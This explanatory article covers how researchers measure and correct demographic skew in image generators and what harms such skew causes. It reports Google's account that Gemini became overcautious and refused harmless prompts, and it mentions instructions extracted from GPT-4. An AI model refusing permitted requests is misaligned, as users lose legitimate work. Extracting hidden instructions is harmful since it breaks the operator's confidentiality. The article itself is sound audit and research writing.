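Verbalized sampling made creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied as single requests did, but asking for a plain list accounts for most of the gain in every row. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found even less benefit from the probabilities. When GPT-4o could give up to 100 answers to simple questions, a plain request for all valid answers covered 92.8% of them, while the original verbalized-sampling prompt covered 77.6%. The same prompt without probabilities covered 76.3%, so the wording of the request mattered far more than the probabilities.

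In the best-known example, Claude 4 Sonnet was asked to name a state and answered "California" 95 times out of 100. With verbalized sampling, it gave that answer five times out of 100 and named 20 states in all. But each request asked for 20 answers, so the 100 answers came from five requests, and the model may have named the same 20 states each time. The method also costs more per request, and output quality fell in smaller models.

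The method is more useful as a diagnostic. For Tülu 3, a tuned version of Meta's Llama 3.1, the variety score for single answers fell from 22.5 in the base model to 5.3 after preference tuning. *Verbalized Sampling* reports a score of about 15 when the tuned model gave lists of answers with probabilities, so roughly two-thirds of the original variety was still available. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that users can't undo the loss after training, but they tested this by switching off the model's reasoning, not by asking for lists. Both results can be true if tuning mainly changes which answer the model gives first.

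### Rewriting, blocking and labelling

If a service rewrites prompts and returns the new wording, the tester can count how often the rewritten prompts mention each trait. Suppose the tester requests "a surgeon" 100 times, and 60 of the rewritten prompts include "woman", 30 include "man" and 10 leave the sex open. If the generator follows the 90 prompts that specify a sex, its own default determines the sex in at most ten images. The tester can measure that default by running the original prompt on the same model without the rewriting step.

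A filter that blocks some finished images can also change who appears in the results. *Uncurated Image-Text Datasets* (2023) found that the gender mentioned in a caption affected whether Stable Diffusion's safety checker flagged the image, especially when the caption mentioned a woman. If the model can be downloaded, a tester can switch the checker off and count again to see whether the gap changes.

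Labelling can create a false gap at any point in this search, because each comparison depends on the labels being equally accurate on both sides. Seshadri and colleagues labelled training and generated images with CLIP and kept only those labelled with at least 90% confidence. If CLIP's confidence is low for women more often in web photographs than in tidy generated portraits, dropping the low-confidence images lowers the share of women only in the training set. Stable Diffusion also uses part of CLIP to process prompts, so a labeller unconnected to the generator would be a useful check.

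### What outsiders can't determine

Someone testing a closed service sees only the combined result of all its stages, and different causes can produce the same result. In the simplified guidance example, a generator that shows 84% men could have learned 84% from its data and use no extra guidance, or have learned 70% and use a scale of 2. Generating more images would make the 84% estimate more precise but wouldn't show which explanation is right. Comparing an old version with a new one usually doesn't isolate the cause either, because developers tend to change several stages at once. Testers can reliably measure the effects of what they control, such as the wording, the language and the account's country.

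Open models can also depend on data that isn't public. CLIP's training data is unreleased, so Seshadri and colleagues couldn't work out how much that data contributed to Stable Diffusion's skew. The preference data for HPSv2.1, one of the reward models in *From Preferences to Prejudice*, is also unreleased.

*Verbalized Sampling* reports a small test of two closed models, GPT-4.1 and Claude 4 Sonnet. The researchers asked each model for every possible answer to "Name a US state", with probabilities, and compared these with the states' shares in RedPajama, a public collection of web text. The Kullback–Leibler divergence was 0.14 for GPT-4.1 and 0.15 for Claude, compared with 0.44 for equal probabilities for every state. The stated probabilities therefore contain some information about how often web pages mention each state. But RedPajama is only a stand-in for training data that the companies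 don't release, and a model could do fairly well just by giving higher probabilities to states with more people.

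## Correcting the outputs and testing the correction

A developer who wants to close a representation gap can change the prompt, steer the model while it generates each image, or retrain the model. Changing the prompt usually takes the least work because it doesn't require modifying the model.

### Adding traits to the prompt

Suppose a service wants its images of surgeons to match the American workforce, where about 26% of surgeons are women. For every 100 requests for "a surgeon", it sends the model "a female surgeon" 26 times and "a male surgeon" 74 times. If the model follows the stated sex 98% of the time, as Stable Diffusion did in Seshadri and colleagues' test, the expected share of women in the images is 0.26 × 0.98 + 0.74 × 0.02, or about 27%.

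*Who Defines Fairness?* describes a tool that works this way. Users can choose the target shares, and when a language model looks up the statistics, the tool records the model's sources and confidence. When the target was equal shares, the tool brought all four generators in the study closer to it.

OpenAI announced a correction for DALL-E 2 on 18 July 2022, in *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2*. It applied when a prompt described a person without specifying race or gender, such as "firefighter", and OpenAI said the aim was to reflect the world's population. In an internal evaluation, users were 12 times more likely to say that the images included people of diverse backgrounds after the correction. This shows that the images changed, but not that they matched the world's population, since users could have given the same answer if the images were more varied than the population.

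OpenAI didn't explain the technique. According to NBC News' *No quick fix*, users suspected that the service was adding words such as "female" or "Black" to their prompts at random. A press report in the AI Incident Database supports this suspicion. It describes some images that contained written words users hadn't asked for, and quotes a researcher who said that generators rarely draw coherent text unless it is in the prompt.

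Later instructions were more explicit. *ChatGPT image bias* (Popular AI, 2026) summarises an account by Vincent Conitzer and Derek Leben of instructions that Leben extracted from GPT-4 in December 2023. The instructions required the model to specify gender and ancestry when it described people for an image, and to give different ancestries "EQUAL probability". The rule was gone a month later. In January 2024, a developer complained that a request for a child named Kate cooking with friends had returned Caucasian, Hispanic, South Asian, Black and Middle Eastern children.

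Rewriting prompts can also change things the correction wasn't meant to affect. Alsudais found that DALL-E 3's rewritten prompts averaged nearly four sentences and often contained the word "traditional", which wasn't in the original prompts. In an experiment that Popular AI describes, 1,891 people tried to reproduce target images, and automatic rewriting removed 58% of DALL-E 3's advantage over DALL-E 2. That figure covers every kind of rewriting, so it doesn't show how much of the loss came from the diversity instructions.

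An instruction about diversity can distort text as well. In *Demographic Injection in Medical Language Models under Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion Prompts*, Mardian and Liu (2026) added one sentence about diversity to medical questions and collected 376,000 answers from 47 models. The share of answers that mentioned a race, sex or social status missing from the question rose from 0.7% to 33.1%. Most additions were general statements about populations and left the answer unchanged. In 0.25% to 2.4% of responses, the model attached the trait to the patient or changed its answer, nearly always to a wrong one. A control sentence of the same length had a far smaller effect, so length wasn't the main cause.

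### Gemini in February 2024

Google's Gemini app began generating images of people at the start of February 2024. Within weeks, users were sharing its pictures of racially diverse German soldiers from the Second World War. *Beyond Overcorrection* (2025) also lists diverse Vikings and female popes. Google switched the feature off on 22 February amid complaints that Gemini often left out white people, Fox Business reported in *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'*.

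The next day, Google senior vice president Prabhakar Raghavan gave two causes in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024). Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people because its users live all over the world, but the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". The model had also become more cautious than Google intended and refused harmless prompts. Raghavan wrote that someone who asks for "a Black teacher in a classroom" or "a white veterinarian with a dog" should get exactly that. He didn't specify whether "tuning" meant rewriting prompts, further training or both.

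A test with only open prompts would have missed both failures. Gemini could have shown a reasonable range of football players and still included women in its images of popes.

Google promised extensive testing before it turned the feature back on. *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation* (2024) measured how much diversity instructions reduced historical accuracy in DALL-E 3 and Stable Diffusion, because Google's feature was still off at the time of the experiments. By January 2026 a newer Google model was generating people, and nearly all of them were labelled white in Balestri's test with neutral prompts. Any correction still in place evidently did little to increase racial diversity on those prompts. But this was a different model from the one in the 2024 app, so the result can't show what Google changed after the pause.

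### Steering during generation

*Fair Diffusion* (2023) leaves the user's prompt unchanged but adds a second push to the guidance that steers the image towards the prompt. This push might be towards "female person" and away from "male person". A lookup table specifies which group is under-represented for each occupation, and the developer decides how often to apply the second push.

The method needs no retraining, but it needs access to the model's internals and corrects only the traits in the table. *FairImagen* (2025) tested a later method that adjusts the numerical form of the prompt. Stronger settings also changed the background and style, and corrections could add women to images even when the historical facts behind the prompt ruled them out.

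Pictures of groups need more precise steering, so *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation* steers each person separately. With the model FLUX.1-dev, the variety of people within each picture rose for all 30 occupations. On a scale from 0 to 1, the smallest gain was for drivers, from 0.480 to 0.578, and the largest was for tailors, from 0.395 to 0.861. The overall racial balance also improved for every occupation, but the balance of men and women did not. Each picture can be mixed without the overall balance being equal. If every picture of three people has one woman and two men, women are still only a third of the people.

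### Retraining on balanced data

If the gap comes from the training images, the developer can change how much weight each one gets in training. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* reported that models trained on filtered data sometimes drew more men and fewer women than models trained on the unfiltered data. To counter this, OpenAI gave some of the filtered data more weight.

If a filter has turned an evenly split collection into one with 60% pictures of men, counting each remaining picture of a woman 1.5 times restores the balance. This only undoes the effect of the filter, so if the original collection had too few women surgeons, the weighted one does too. Weighting also can't add variety, since ten pictures of Black women firefighters remain the same ten however often they are used in training.

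New pictures can add that variety, but someone has to collect or generate them, and later tuning can bring the skew back. In its 2025 addendum, OpenAI said it planned to include more diverse examples in later training. Its two most recent system cards contain no figures showing whether this worked.

### Training towards stated shares

A developer can also train the model towards the target. The model generates a batch of images, a classifier labels the people in them, and training adjusts the model to bring its output closer to the target. Shen, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Finetuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models for Fairness*, trained a model towards 75% young and 25% old people while also balancing gender and race. The same approach could use labour figures as the target.

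Onoda, Parmas and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Axis Max@K Reinforcement Learning for Representative Diversity in Text-to-Image Generation*, reward a model for covering every group in a small set of images. If *q* is a group's share of the outputs, the expected number of groups in a set of *k* images is

Σ [1 − (1 − *q*)^*k*].

For two images and a 90/10 split, this is 0.99 + 0.19 = 1.18. An even split gives the maximum, 0.75 + 0.75 = 1.50, so the reward pushes the model towards equal shares.

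The researchers trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium this way and tested it on 200 occupations that weren't in the training prompts. The table shows their fairness scores for five racial groups, as labelled by FairFace, converted into total variation distance (TVD) from equal shares. PickScore predicts which images people prefer, and the last column shows how well the images fit the prompt.

| Method | TVD | PickScore | Fit with prompt |
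|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.40 | 0.784 | 0.222 |
| FairImagen | 0.39 | 0.731 | 0.152 |
| Weak Guidance (steering) | 0.21 | 0.733 | 0.156 |
| Training for coverage | 0.18 | 0.793 | 0.225 |

The trained model came closest to equal shares without losing quality. The comparison is a little unfair to the other two methods, because Onoda and colleagues chose the settings that gave each its best fairness score, and gentler settings might have preserved more quality. Programs produced all the scores, though two of the three that labelled race were not used in the training.

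The TVD also pools all 200 occupations, which makes the correction look better than it is. A generator that drew the five groups equally often would show all five in 86% of sets of 16 images. The trained model did so in 19%, up from 9% before training. The method is also limited to rewarding groups that the model already draws sometimes.

### Multi-Group Proportional Representation

Correcting for one trait can leave combinations of traits badly misrepresented. In *Multi-Group Proportional Representation for Text-to-Image Models*, Jung, Oesterling and colleagues (2025) developed a way to measure this problem and a way to train models to reduce it.

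Their measure, MPR, searches for the grouping of people on which the images and the reference differ most. A rule *c* looks at a person's traits and gives a score of +1 or −1. MPR is the largest difference that any permitted rule can find:

MPR = max over *c* of |average of *c* in the images − average of *c* in the reference|.

In the earlier example, 100 images show 50 women and 20 Black people, but no Black women. In the reference, 10 people in 100 are Black women, 10 are Black men, 40 are other women and 40 are other men. A rule that uses only sex or only race gives the same average for the images and the reference. But a rule that gives +1 to Black men and to women who aren't Black, and −1 to everyone else, averages (20 + 50 − 0 − 30)/100, or 0.40, for the images and 0 for the reference. No other rule gives a larger gap, so the MPR is 0.40. For rules of this kind, MPR is always twice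 the TVD for the worst set of traits.

The tester chooses how many traits a rule may combine. Ten yes-or-no traits give 1,024 combinations, far too many to estimate from 100 images, so limiting each rule to two or three traits keeps the measurement practical. Jung and colleagues generally used 1,000 images.

On Stable Diffusion 1.4's images of CEOs, existing corrections for gender worked much less well when the measure also included age and race. One of them, UCE, did worse than no correction when the measure included race.

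To correct the model, they repeated these steps 10,000 times:

1. Generate eight images with the model in training and eight with the original model.
2. Add the new images to a store of the 32 most recent ones.
3. Find the rule that separates the stored images most strongly from the reference, and add it to a store of up to 32 rules.
4. Adjust the model to reduce the gaps for all the stored rules, with a penalty for images that drift too far from the original model's.

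The rules are stored because a model trained only against the latest rule might correct gender, then lose that progress while correcting race. The reference was FairFace's balanced test photographs. The table gives averages for pilots, chefs, therapists, taxi drivers, flight attendants, housekeepers and nurses.

| Method | MPR, gender | MPR, gender, age and race | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 1.18 | 1.89 | 0.31 |
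| Entigen (adds a sentence to the prompt) | 1.05 | 1.61 | 0.30 |
| UCE (edits the model) | 0.80 | 1.56 | 0.31 |
| Fair Diffusion | 0.27 | 1.32 | 0.31 |
| ITI-GEN (learns additions to the prompt) | 0.13 | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| MPR training | 0.08 | 0.25 | 0.30 |

Fair Diffusion, UCE and Entigen corrected only gender here, so their poor results in the middle column are unsurprising. ITI-GEN is the fairer rival, since it also targeted all three traits. MPR training beat it on both gaps and on the CLIP score. (The 1.18 in the top row is higher than the ±1 rules allow for two sexes and a nearly even reference. Jung and colleagues probably used a variant of MPR based on weighted sums of traits, so the table's figures aren't comparable with the 0.40 in the example.)

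The evidence on image quality is weaker, because an image of a nurse with distorted hands can still get a high CLIP score. Raising the penalty's strength from about 0.35 to 1 improved the CLIP score from 0.292 to 0.306 but increased the gap from 0.235 to 0.335. The paper's text describes the gap as shrinking, which contradicts its own figures.

Jung and colleagues appear to have used the same seven occupations and the same classifiers for both training and testing. Those classifiers were right about race only 77% of the time on photographs. A test on new occupations with an independent classifier, like the one Onoda and colleagues ran, would be more convincing.

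The paper also tested a prompt with a factual answer, a programmer of ENIAC, an early computer whose six programmers were women. It compared the outputs with an even split between women and men and with the top 100 Google image results, which mostly showed women. Fair Diffusion reduced the gap with the even split from 0.40 to 0.03. Because the uncorrected model showed mostly men, this also reduced the gap with the Google results, from 0.69 to 0.32, but the images still showed too few women. ITI-GEN increased the gap with the Google results to 0.83. Jung and colleagues didn't report how their own trained model handled this prompt.

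### People alone and in groups in 2026

Entezami, Lan and Endres (2026), in *Generative AI May Reinforce Social Biases in Software Engineering Education*, tested two recent commercial models, OpenAI's GPT Image 2 and Google's Imagen 4. They took 25 prompts from the topics of university courses and made 10 images per prompt with each model. Adding up their counts gives these shares of women:

| | GPT Image 2 | Imagen 4 |
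|---|---|---|
| People shown alone | 7% of 134 | 16% of 114 |
| People in groups | 46% of 460 | 20% of 788 |

About 24% of American bachelor's students in computer science are women, according to a survey that Entezami and colleagues cite. In GPT Image 2's images, women made up far less than 24% of the people shown alone, but nearly twice that share of the people in groups. Imagen 4's groups came closer to 24%, though the annotators couldn't assign a sex to 16% of the people in them. Ten of the 18 women Imagen showed alone came from one category, the use of AI, in which everyone shown alone was a woman.

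OpenAI's own 2025 figures for GPT-4o had a milder version of this pattern. A hidden instruction to balance group pictures would produce such a difference, but so would training data in which group pictures are more mixed than portraits.

A tester could look for forced balance by counting the women in each picture. If the model chose each person's sex independently with even odds, 37.5% of pictures of four people would have exactly two women, and 12.5% would show only one sex. If nearly every picture has exactly two women, something is balancing the group. A tester can't distinguish between these cases using the totals that Entezami and colleagues published.

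### When the average hides the errors

GPT Image 2's two shares of women, 7% and 46%, average about 26%. This is close to the share among students, but neither kind of picture has a share of women near 26%.

The same thing can happen across occupations. Suppose a generator exaggerates occupational stereotypes, and its developer corrects it by making it show women in half the images for every job. The workforce column uses the Bureau of Labor Statistics figures for 2025, and the other two columns are invented.

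| Share of women | Workforce | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefighters | 5% | 0% | 50% |
| Surgeons | 26% | 4% | 50% |
| Registered nurses | 87% | 100% | 50% |
| Preschool and kindergarten teachers | 97% | 100% | 50% |
| Average | 54% | 51% | 50% |
| Average size of the gap | – | 11 points | 38 points |

On average, both versions are within four points of the workforce, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. Before the correction, the generator shows too few women in the two mostly male jobs and too many in the two mostly female ones. Afterwards the errors are reversed and more than three times as large. The correction succeeded completely if the developer's target was equal shares, but it moved every occupation further from the workforce. To measure the size of the errors, the tester has to calculate the gap for each occupation and drop the minus signs before averaging.

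A correction can also fail if the training prompts produce the opposite bias from the prompts it is meant to fix. When Onoda and colleagues trained FLUX.1-dev on neutral prompts about people, the gender balance for occupations didn't improve, because images from the neutral prompts skewed towards one sex and images from the occupation prompts towards the other. Training on occupation prompts did improve the balance.

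### A re-test in four parts

A tester can run the following prompts before and after a correction, with the same labelling method and reference each time.

| Part | Example | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Open prompts | "a surgeon" | Gap from the reference for each prompt |
| Prompts with a factual answer | "a US senator in 1850" | Share of images with a wrong trait |
| Prompts with a stated trait | "a white veterinarian with a dog" | Share that follow the request, and refusals |
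| Image quality by group | "a female surgeon", "a male surgeon" | Faults and ratings for each group |

**Open prompts.** These should include occupations that the developer didn't use in training or put in a lookup table, and both single people and groups. With 100 images before and 100 after, the margin of error for the change in a share near 50% is

1.96 × √(0.25/100 + 0.25/100),

or about 14 percentage points. A smaller improvement on one prompt could be due to chance.

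The list of prompts with a factual answer should include cases in which the answer isn't a white man, such as the ENIAC programmers or patients with eclampsia. Otherwise a generator that always shows white men would get a perfect score. OpenAI's test of ahistorical images covers these prompts, but a developer could pass it by removing the correction, so its results are useful only alongside those from the open prompts.

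When a prompt states a trait, the tester should change only that trait, for example by asking for a Black, white, Asian and Hispanic teacher in turn, and count refusals separately for each group. An overall average could hide a problem. If a service refuses 20% of requests for one group and none for the other three, the overall refusal rate is only 5%. OpenAI's stated policy in 2025 was to follow an explicit request even if the result was historically inaccurate, so a tester can also ask for "a female pope". The service should draw a woman for that prompt but not for "a pope".

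**Image quality by group.** After a correction, a generator's overall quality score can fall even if no group's images get worse. Suppose 2% of its images of men have visible faults, compared with 12% of its images of women. If 90 of every 100 images show men and 10 show women, the overall fault rate is 3%. After a correction to 50 of each, it is 7%. A developer who looked only at the overall rate might blame the correction, although the model was always worse at drawing women. People should judge the images without knowing which version made them. Automatic scores are risky here because Abdel Magid and colleagues found that some favour images of white people.

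Popular AI reports that one of OpenAI's developer interfaces returns the revised prompt with each image, so a tester using it can also check whether a correction is made by rewriting the prompt.

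## Judging harm and fairness

A representation gap is a harm only if it makes someone worse off, and most audits don't check whether it does. Stanford HAI's *Demographic Stereotypes in Text-to-Image Generation* (2023), a policy brief by Bianchi and colleagues, warned that stereotyped images "can lead to increased hostility, discrimination, and violence", but their tests didn't examine how the images affect people who see them.

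The size of a gap is also a poor guide to how much it matters. AlDahoul, Rahwan and Zaki (2024), in *AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization*, made 10,000 images with SDXL for each of 32 professions. Their classifier labelled 52% of the musicians and 54% of the cleaners as Black. Both figures exceed the Black share of the American population by nearly the same amount. But the pictures of cleaners link Black people with low-paid work, and most people would probably mind them more. No distance measure includes that judgement, so the tester has to make it separately.

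Researchers mostly claim four kinds of harm. Viewers may learn a false picture of society, people may lose interest in jobs where they never see anyone like themselves, stereotypes may affect decisions about real people, and the tool may be less useful to some users than to others. The evidence is much stronger for some of these harms than for others.

### What viewers learn

Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, showed participants photographs of six people at a time (a man and a woman from each of three groups: white, Asian and Black) and asked which person was most likely to be a financial manager. Each participant did this 100 times. Some then looked at Stable Diffusion's pictures of financial managers, three at a time for 1.5 seconds, while a control group looked at abstract patterns. White men made up 85%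 of the generated managers. Everyone then repeated the first task.

| Group | Chose a white man, before | Chose a white man, after |
|---|---|---|
| Saw generated managers | 32.4% | 38.2% |
| Saw abstract patterns | 28.4% | 27.3% |

The difference between the two changes is 7 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 1 to 13. The interval is so wide because there were only 100 participants, apparently 50 in each group. The effect size, *d*, was 0.46 standard deviations. Psychologists usually call 0.2 small and 0.5 medium. Glickman and Sharot found the same effect in a follow-up with a slightly different task.

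The images seem to have made people less accurate, at least about sex. The share of choices that were men, counting all three groups together, rose from 53.7% to 58.4%, while men hold 44.3% of these jobs in the United States. But the participants answered right after seeing the images, and Glickman and Sharot say nobody yet knows how long the effect lasts.

AlDahoul and colleagues ran four survey experiments with American participants. In each, people looked at six generated images, described the person in each, then estimated a percentage, such as the share of American chefs who are white. Some participants saw a stereotyped set, such as six white chefs, and others saw a varied set, such as one chef from each of six racial groups. Another 135 people per question answered without seeing images. The other three experiments asked about men in occupations such as accounting, beards among Middle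 Eastern men, and head coverings among Middle Eastern women.

The varied sets lowered the estimates on all four questions. The stereotyped sets raised them on three but did not significantly change the estimated share of white people in an occupation. The paper's main text gives significance levels but not how far the estimates moved. Participants had to note each pictured person's race, sex or beard just before the question about it, which is much closer attention than people usually pay to a picture.

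AlDahoul and colleagues describe the lower estimates as a reduction in bias, but a lower estimate isn't always more accurate. In the varied set of chefs, one person in six was white, compared with well over half of the American population. Someone who relied on that set would badly underestimate the share of white chefs. To show whether images mislead people or correct them, an experiment has to compare people's estimates with the true figures.

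Telling participants that an artist, rather than an AI system, had made the images had no significant effect. In a separate experiment by Glickman and Sharot, people who saw an AI system's judgements of facial expressions picked up less of its bias if they thought the judgements came from a person. People's beliefs about the source may therefore matter more for advice than for images.

The largest of these studies, *Biased AI Outputs Can Impact Humans' Implicit Bias* (Sim, Brigham and colleagues, 2025), found the least effect. It included three online experiments with 1,881 Americans, who thought they were evaluating a new image generator. Participants picked prompts from a list, including 12 stereotyped occupations such as physicist and nurse, and saw four images for each. The researchers controlled how many of the four showed women.

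Participants then took an implicit association test, which measures how quickly people sort words with two keys. Someone who is faster when words for men share a key with words such as "genius" gets a positive score, which psychologists read as an automatic link between men and brilliance. These are the average scores:

| Images of people in the 12 occupations | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
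| None, only objects such as books | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| No generator at all | – | 0.18 | – |
| All four fit the stereotype | 0.18 | – | – |
| Three fit it, one picked at random | 0.15 | – | – |
| Two women and two men | 0.22 | – | 0.17 |
| All four contradict the stereotype | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

Stereotyped images didn't raise the scores. The groups were large enough to rule out an increase of more than about 0.16 standard deviations from seeing the all-stereotyped set, but a smaller increase is possible. Sim and colleagues suggest that the participants already held the stereotype, so a few more examples added little.

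Images that contradicted the stereotype lowered the scores in the first study (*d* = 0.29). In the second, the drop was significant only compared with people who had used no generator (*d* = 0.21), and in the third there was no drop. Sim and colleagues point out that the third study took place in February 2025, shortly after the presidential inauguration, when people may have been tired of news about diversity. Chance is a simpler explanation, because the three comparisons with the objects-only group average about 0.11 standard deviations, with a margin of error of about 0.12, so the true effect could be zero. The images also made no difference to what people openly said about men, women and brilliance.

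Later papers don't always report this accurately. Mucher and colleagues, in *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators*, cite Sim and colleagues for the claim that exposure to biased AI output measurably increases implicit bias. Sim and colleagues looked for that effect and didn't find it.

The three teams' results can all be true. Glickman and Sharot, like AlDahoul and colleagues, asked about the same kind of person the images had just shown, while the association test measures a much more general link between men and intelligence. Looking at pictures for a few minutes may well change people's answers about accountants without changing that link. No other team appears to have repeated any of these image experiments by late 2026.

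Pictures made by people can have similar effects. *Online images amplify gender bias*, a 2024 study by Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues, found in a nationally representative experiment that people who searched Google for images of occupations showed more gender bias than those who searched for written descriptions. According to Neuroscience News, the stronger bias was still there three days later. *Inclusive content reduces racial and gender biases* (2024) found that varied magazine and film-poster images can reduce bias in how people see minorities. So a generated picture may do no more harm than the stock photograph it replaces, unless its skew is worse or people see many more such pictures.

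All of this evidence comes from experiments in which researchers chose the material or the task. None followed people who came across generated images in daily life. Sim and colleagues found that more frequent users of image generators expressed more sexist attitudes, but this is only a correlation. Men scored higher on hostile sexism, so if men also use generators more, that alone could produce the correlation.

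Glickman and Sharot argue that even temporary effects could matter because so many people see these images, citing an estimate of 15 billion generated images in circulation. The concern is reasonable, but multiplying a laboratory effect by the number of viewers would overstate the harm if the effect fades within an hour or if people also meet real financial managers.

### Discouragement

Mucher and colleagues begin their paper with an imagined schoolgirl who asks an AI system for a picture of a lawyer. It shows a white man, and after six tries she has learned that lawyers don't look like her. AlDahoul and colleagues raise a similar worry, citing *stereotype threat*, the theory that people perform worse when they are aware of a negative stereotype about their group.

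Some indirect evidence supports this. Sim and colleagues review research showing that children link brilliance with men by about age six, and that fewer women stay in fields whose members think success requires brilliance. But that research isn't about generated pictures, and the second finding is a correlation. The exposure experiments all measured beliefs about other people, not whether anyone had lost interest in a job. None included children, whose beliefs Glickman and Sharot expect to be easier to change.

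Discouragement is therefore plausible but nearly untested. Researchers could test it directly by showing pupils different sets of generated scientists over a school term, then comparing which courses they chose. They would need parents' consent and a plan to correct any false impressions afterwards.

### Decisions about real people

Sim and colleagues cite an experiment by Vlasceanu and Amodio (2022) in which people who had seen stereotyped image-search results favoured men more in hiring decisions than people who had seen less stereotyped results. An effect on hiring decisions is closer to a concrete harm than a change in beliefs is, though the pictures came from a search engine rather than an AI generator.

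The evidence for text is more recent. In *Contaminated Collaboration* (2026), participants read a biography and wrote an essay recommending a career for the person described. Some had help from a language model that the researchers had made biased, some had help from a neutral model, and some had no help from a model. All participants wrote the final text themselves.

| Writing help | Essays recommending a job that fits the stereotype |
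|---|---|
| Biased model | 71.4% |
| None | 45.0% |
| Neutral model | 39.0% |

The odds of a stereotyped recommendation were 3.9 times as high with the biased model as with the neutral one, and 3.1 times as high as with no model. That is a large effect, but the model was deliberately biased, and ordinary assistants may be less biased.

The neutral model's low score is also slightly misleading. Writers who used it recommended stereotypically male jobs for 62% of the men and 60% of the women. The 60% lowers the score, because a male-typed job for a woman doesn't count as fitting the stereotype. The model had mostly steered everyone towards the same kind of job, but a tester who looked only at the 39% would conclude that it had reduced stereotyping.

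A biased model doesn't always pull people in the direction of its bias. In *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction*, Allan, Azcona and colleagues (2025) studied how 782 people responded to character descriptions by GPT-3.5. Stereotypes could be reversed as well as amplified. The researchers also point out that a claim of amplification needs a baseline measure of how biased people were before they used the system.

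People also choose which generated pictures to publish. In *Stereotypes in Artificial Intelligence-Generated Content*, Gao, Xia and Zhong (2025) ran five experiments with 2,994 American adults and found that the more stereotyped images people had to choose from, the more likely they were to pick one. Chance explains part of this, because if three of the four images on offer are stereotyped, someone who picks at random will choose a stereotyped one 75% of the time. The paper also attributes some of the choices to biases people already had. Knowing about the problem made people avoid stereotypes they considered harmful, but not ones they considered harmless.

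### Who gets less use from the tool

Of the possible harms, an audit can show exclusion from use most directly, because it is visible in the outputs and doesn't depend on what viewers think. AlDahoul and colleagues found that 3% of the people in SDXL's pictures of "a person" were Asian. At that rate, a user who wants an Asian person but doesn't say so in the prompt will need about 33 images on average to get one. For some prompts, trying again is pointless, as with firefighters, where their classifier found essentially no women in 10,000 SDXL images.

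Users can usually get a picture of a female firefighter by asking for "a female firefighter". Adding a word is a minor inconvenience for one picture, but a bigger one for somebody who has to do it in every request while other users never do. Extra words also don't help if the service refuses the longer prompt, draws the group badly or gives everyone in it the same face. In AlDahoul and colleagues' test, SDXL's pictures of Middle Eastern people were the most alike of any racial group, and its pictures of white people were the least alike.

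A tester can measure this harm by giving people from different groups the same task, such as making a usable picture of themselves at work, and recording how many attempts they need, how long they take and how often they fail. If the results differ between groups, the generator serves some groups worse than others, whichever reference distribution is right.

### Should developers alter the shares?

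Critics argue that matching real-world shares reproduces past exclusion. Mucher and colleagues give the example of American lawyers, of whom only 5% are Black. If a generator matched that figure exactly, it would close the representation gap, but the schoolgirl in their story would still have about a 74% chance (0.95⁶) of seeing no Black lawyer in six pictures.

Critics of altered shares answer that such pictures mislead people. Exposure experiments support them more than is usually acknowledged. AlDahoul and colleagues found that viewers' estimates moved towards whatever the images showed, so a set with one white chef can mislead viewers just as a set with six can. Viewers might even conclude that a profession has solved a problem it still has. A company that alters the shares also answers millions of requests according to its own opinion of how society should look, often without telling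 users.

The best reply to the charge that adjusting a generator imposes a view is that no generator is neutral to begin with. How often it shows each group before any adjustment depends on the training images, filters and tuning that somebody chose, and users didn't agree to those choices either. Not adjusting a generator that shows no women firefighters would also be a decision.

Supporters of accuracy can accept this and still say that a published statistic is a better target than an ideal. Outsiders can check a company's output against labour figures, but not whether it has chosen the right ideal. A different company or government could also use the same tools to show fewer women or minorities than there are, and justify it the same way, by saying that the pictures show society as it ought to be. Supporters can also point out that the harm to the schoolgirl is so far untested, while the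 error in the shares is measurable.

In their third study, Sim and colleagues asked people to choose a policy for images of occupations:

| Policy | Chose it |
|---|---|
| Accurate shares | 44% |
| Equal shares | 32.4% |
| It doesn't matter | 18.3% |
| More women than men, if this helps to reduce inequality | 4% |
| Exaggerated differences | 1.3% |

This fits with Richter and colleagues' finding that users tend to prefer the proportions they believe to be real. But women's preferences varied with the images they had seen. Accurate shares were the most popular choice among women who had seen only objects, while women who had seen balanced or counter-stereotypical images mostly chose equal shares. Men preferred accurate shares whatever they had seen.

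Many audits find that generators exaggerate real differences between groups, which hardly anyone wants. In SDXL's images, almost no firefighters and 99% of nurses were women. Matching the real American shares would also bring both occupations closer to an even split, so people disagree only about whether to go beyond those shares. A developer who does so can partly address the objection to it by letting users turn the adjustment off.

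### Demographic targets in American law

An American public school that buys an image generator might want to require that a certain share of the lawyers in the generator's pictures be Black. Mucher and colleagues see two constitutional problems with such a requirement.

One legal objection is *racial balancing*, adjusting the numbers of people of each race to match the surrounding population. In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), the Supreme Court ruled against race-conscious university admissions and treated racial balancing as plainly unconstitutional. The other is *compelled speech*. A public body that required a company to meet demographic targets could be forcing it to express a view it doesn't hold. The body would then have to show that the rule was narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest, which is difficult.

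The second problem seems more serious than the first. The admissions case concerned real applicants competing for a limited number of places, while a generated lawyer takes nobody's place. Mucher and colleagues draw a similar distinction in defending their own audit. They argue that the Constitution restricts classifying people by race to hand out benefits or burdens, but not to look for discrimination. They cite the long use of test applicants in housing and employment cases, and a New York City law that requires yearly bias audits of automated hiring tools.

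This is also why their prompts use occupations, places and surnames and never mention race. The precedents come from three areas of discrimination law:

- **Names.** In employment cases, bias against "ethnic" names can be evidence of discrimination by national origin.
- **Neighbourhoods.** Refusing mortgages because of where applicants live can show racial discrimination in lending.
- **Districts.** Courts look closely at strangely shaped voting districts that separate mostly minority neighbourhoods from others.

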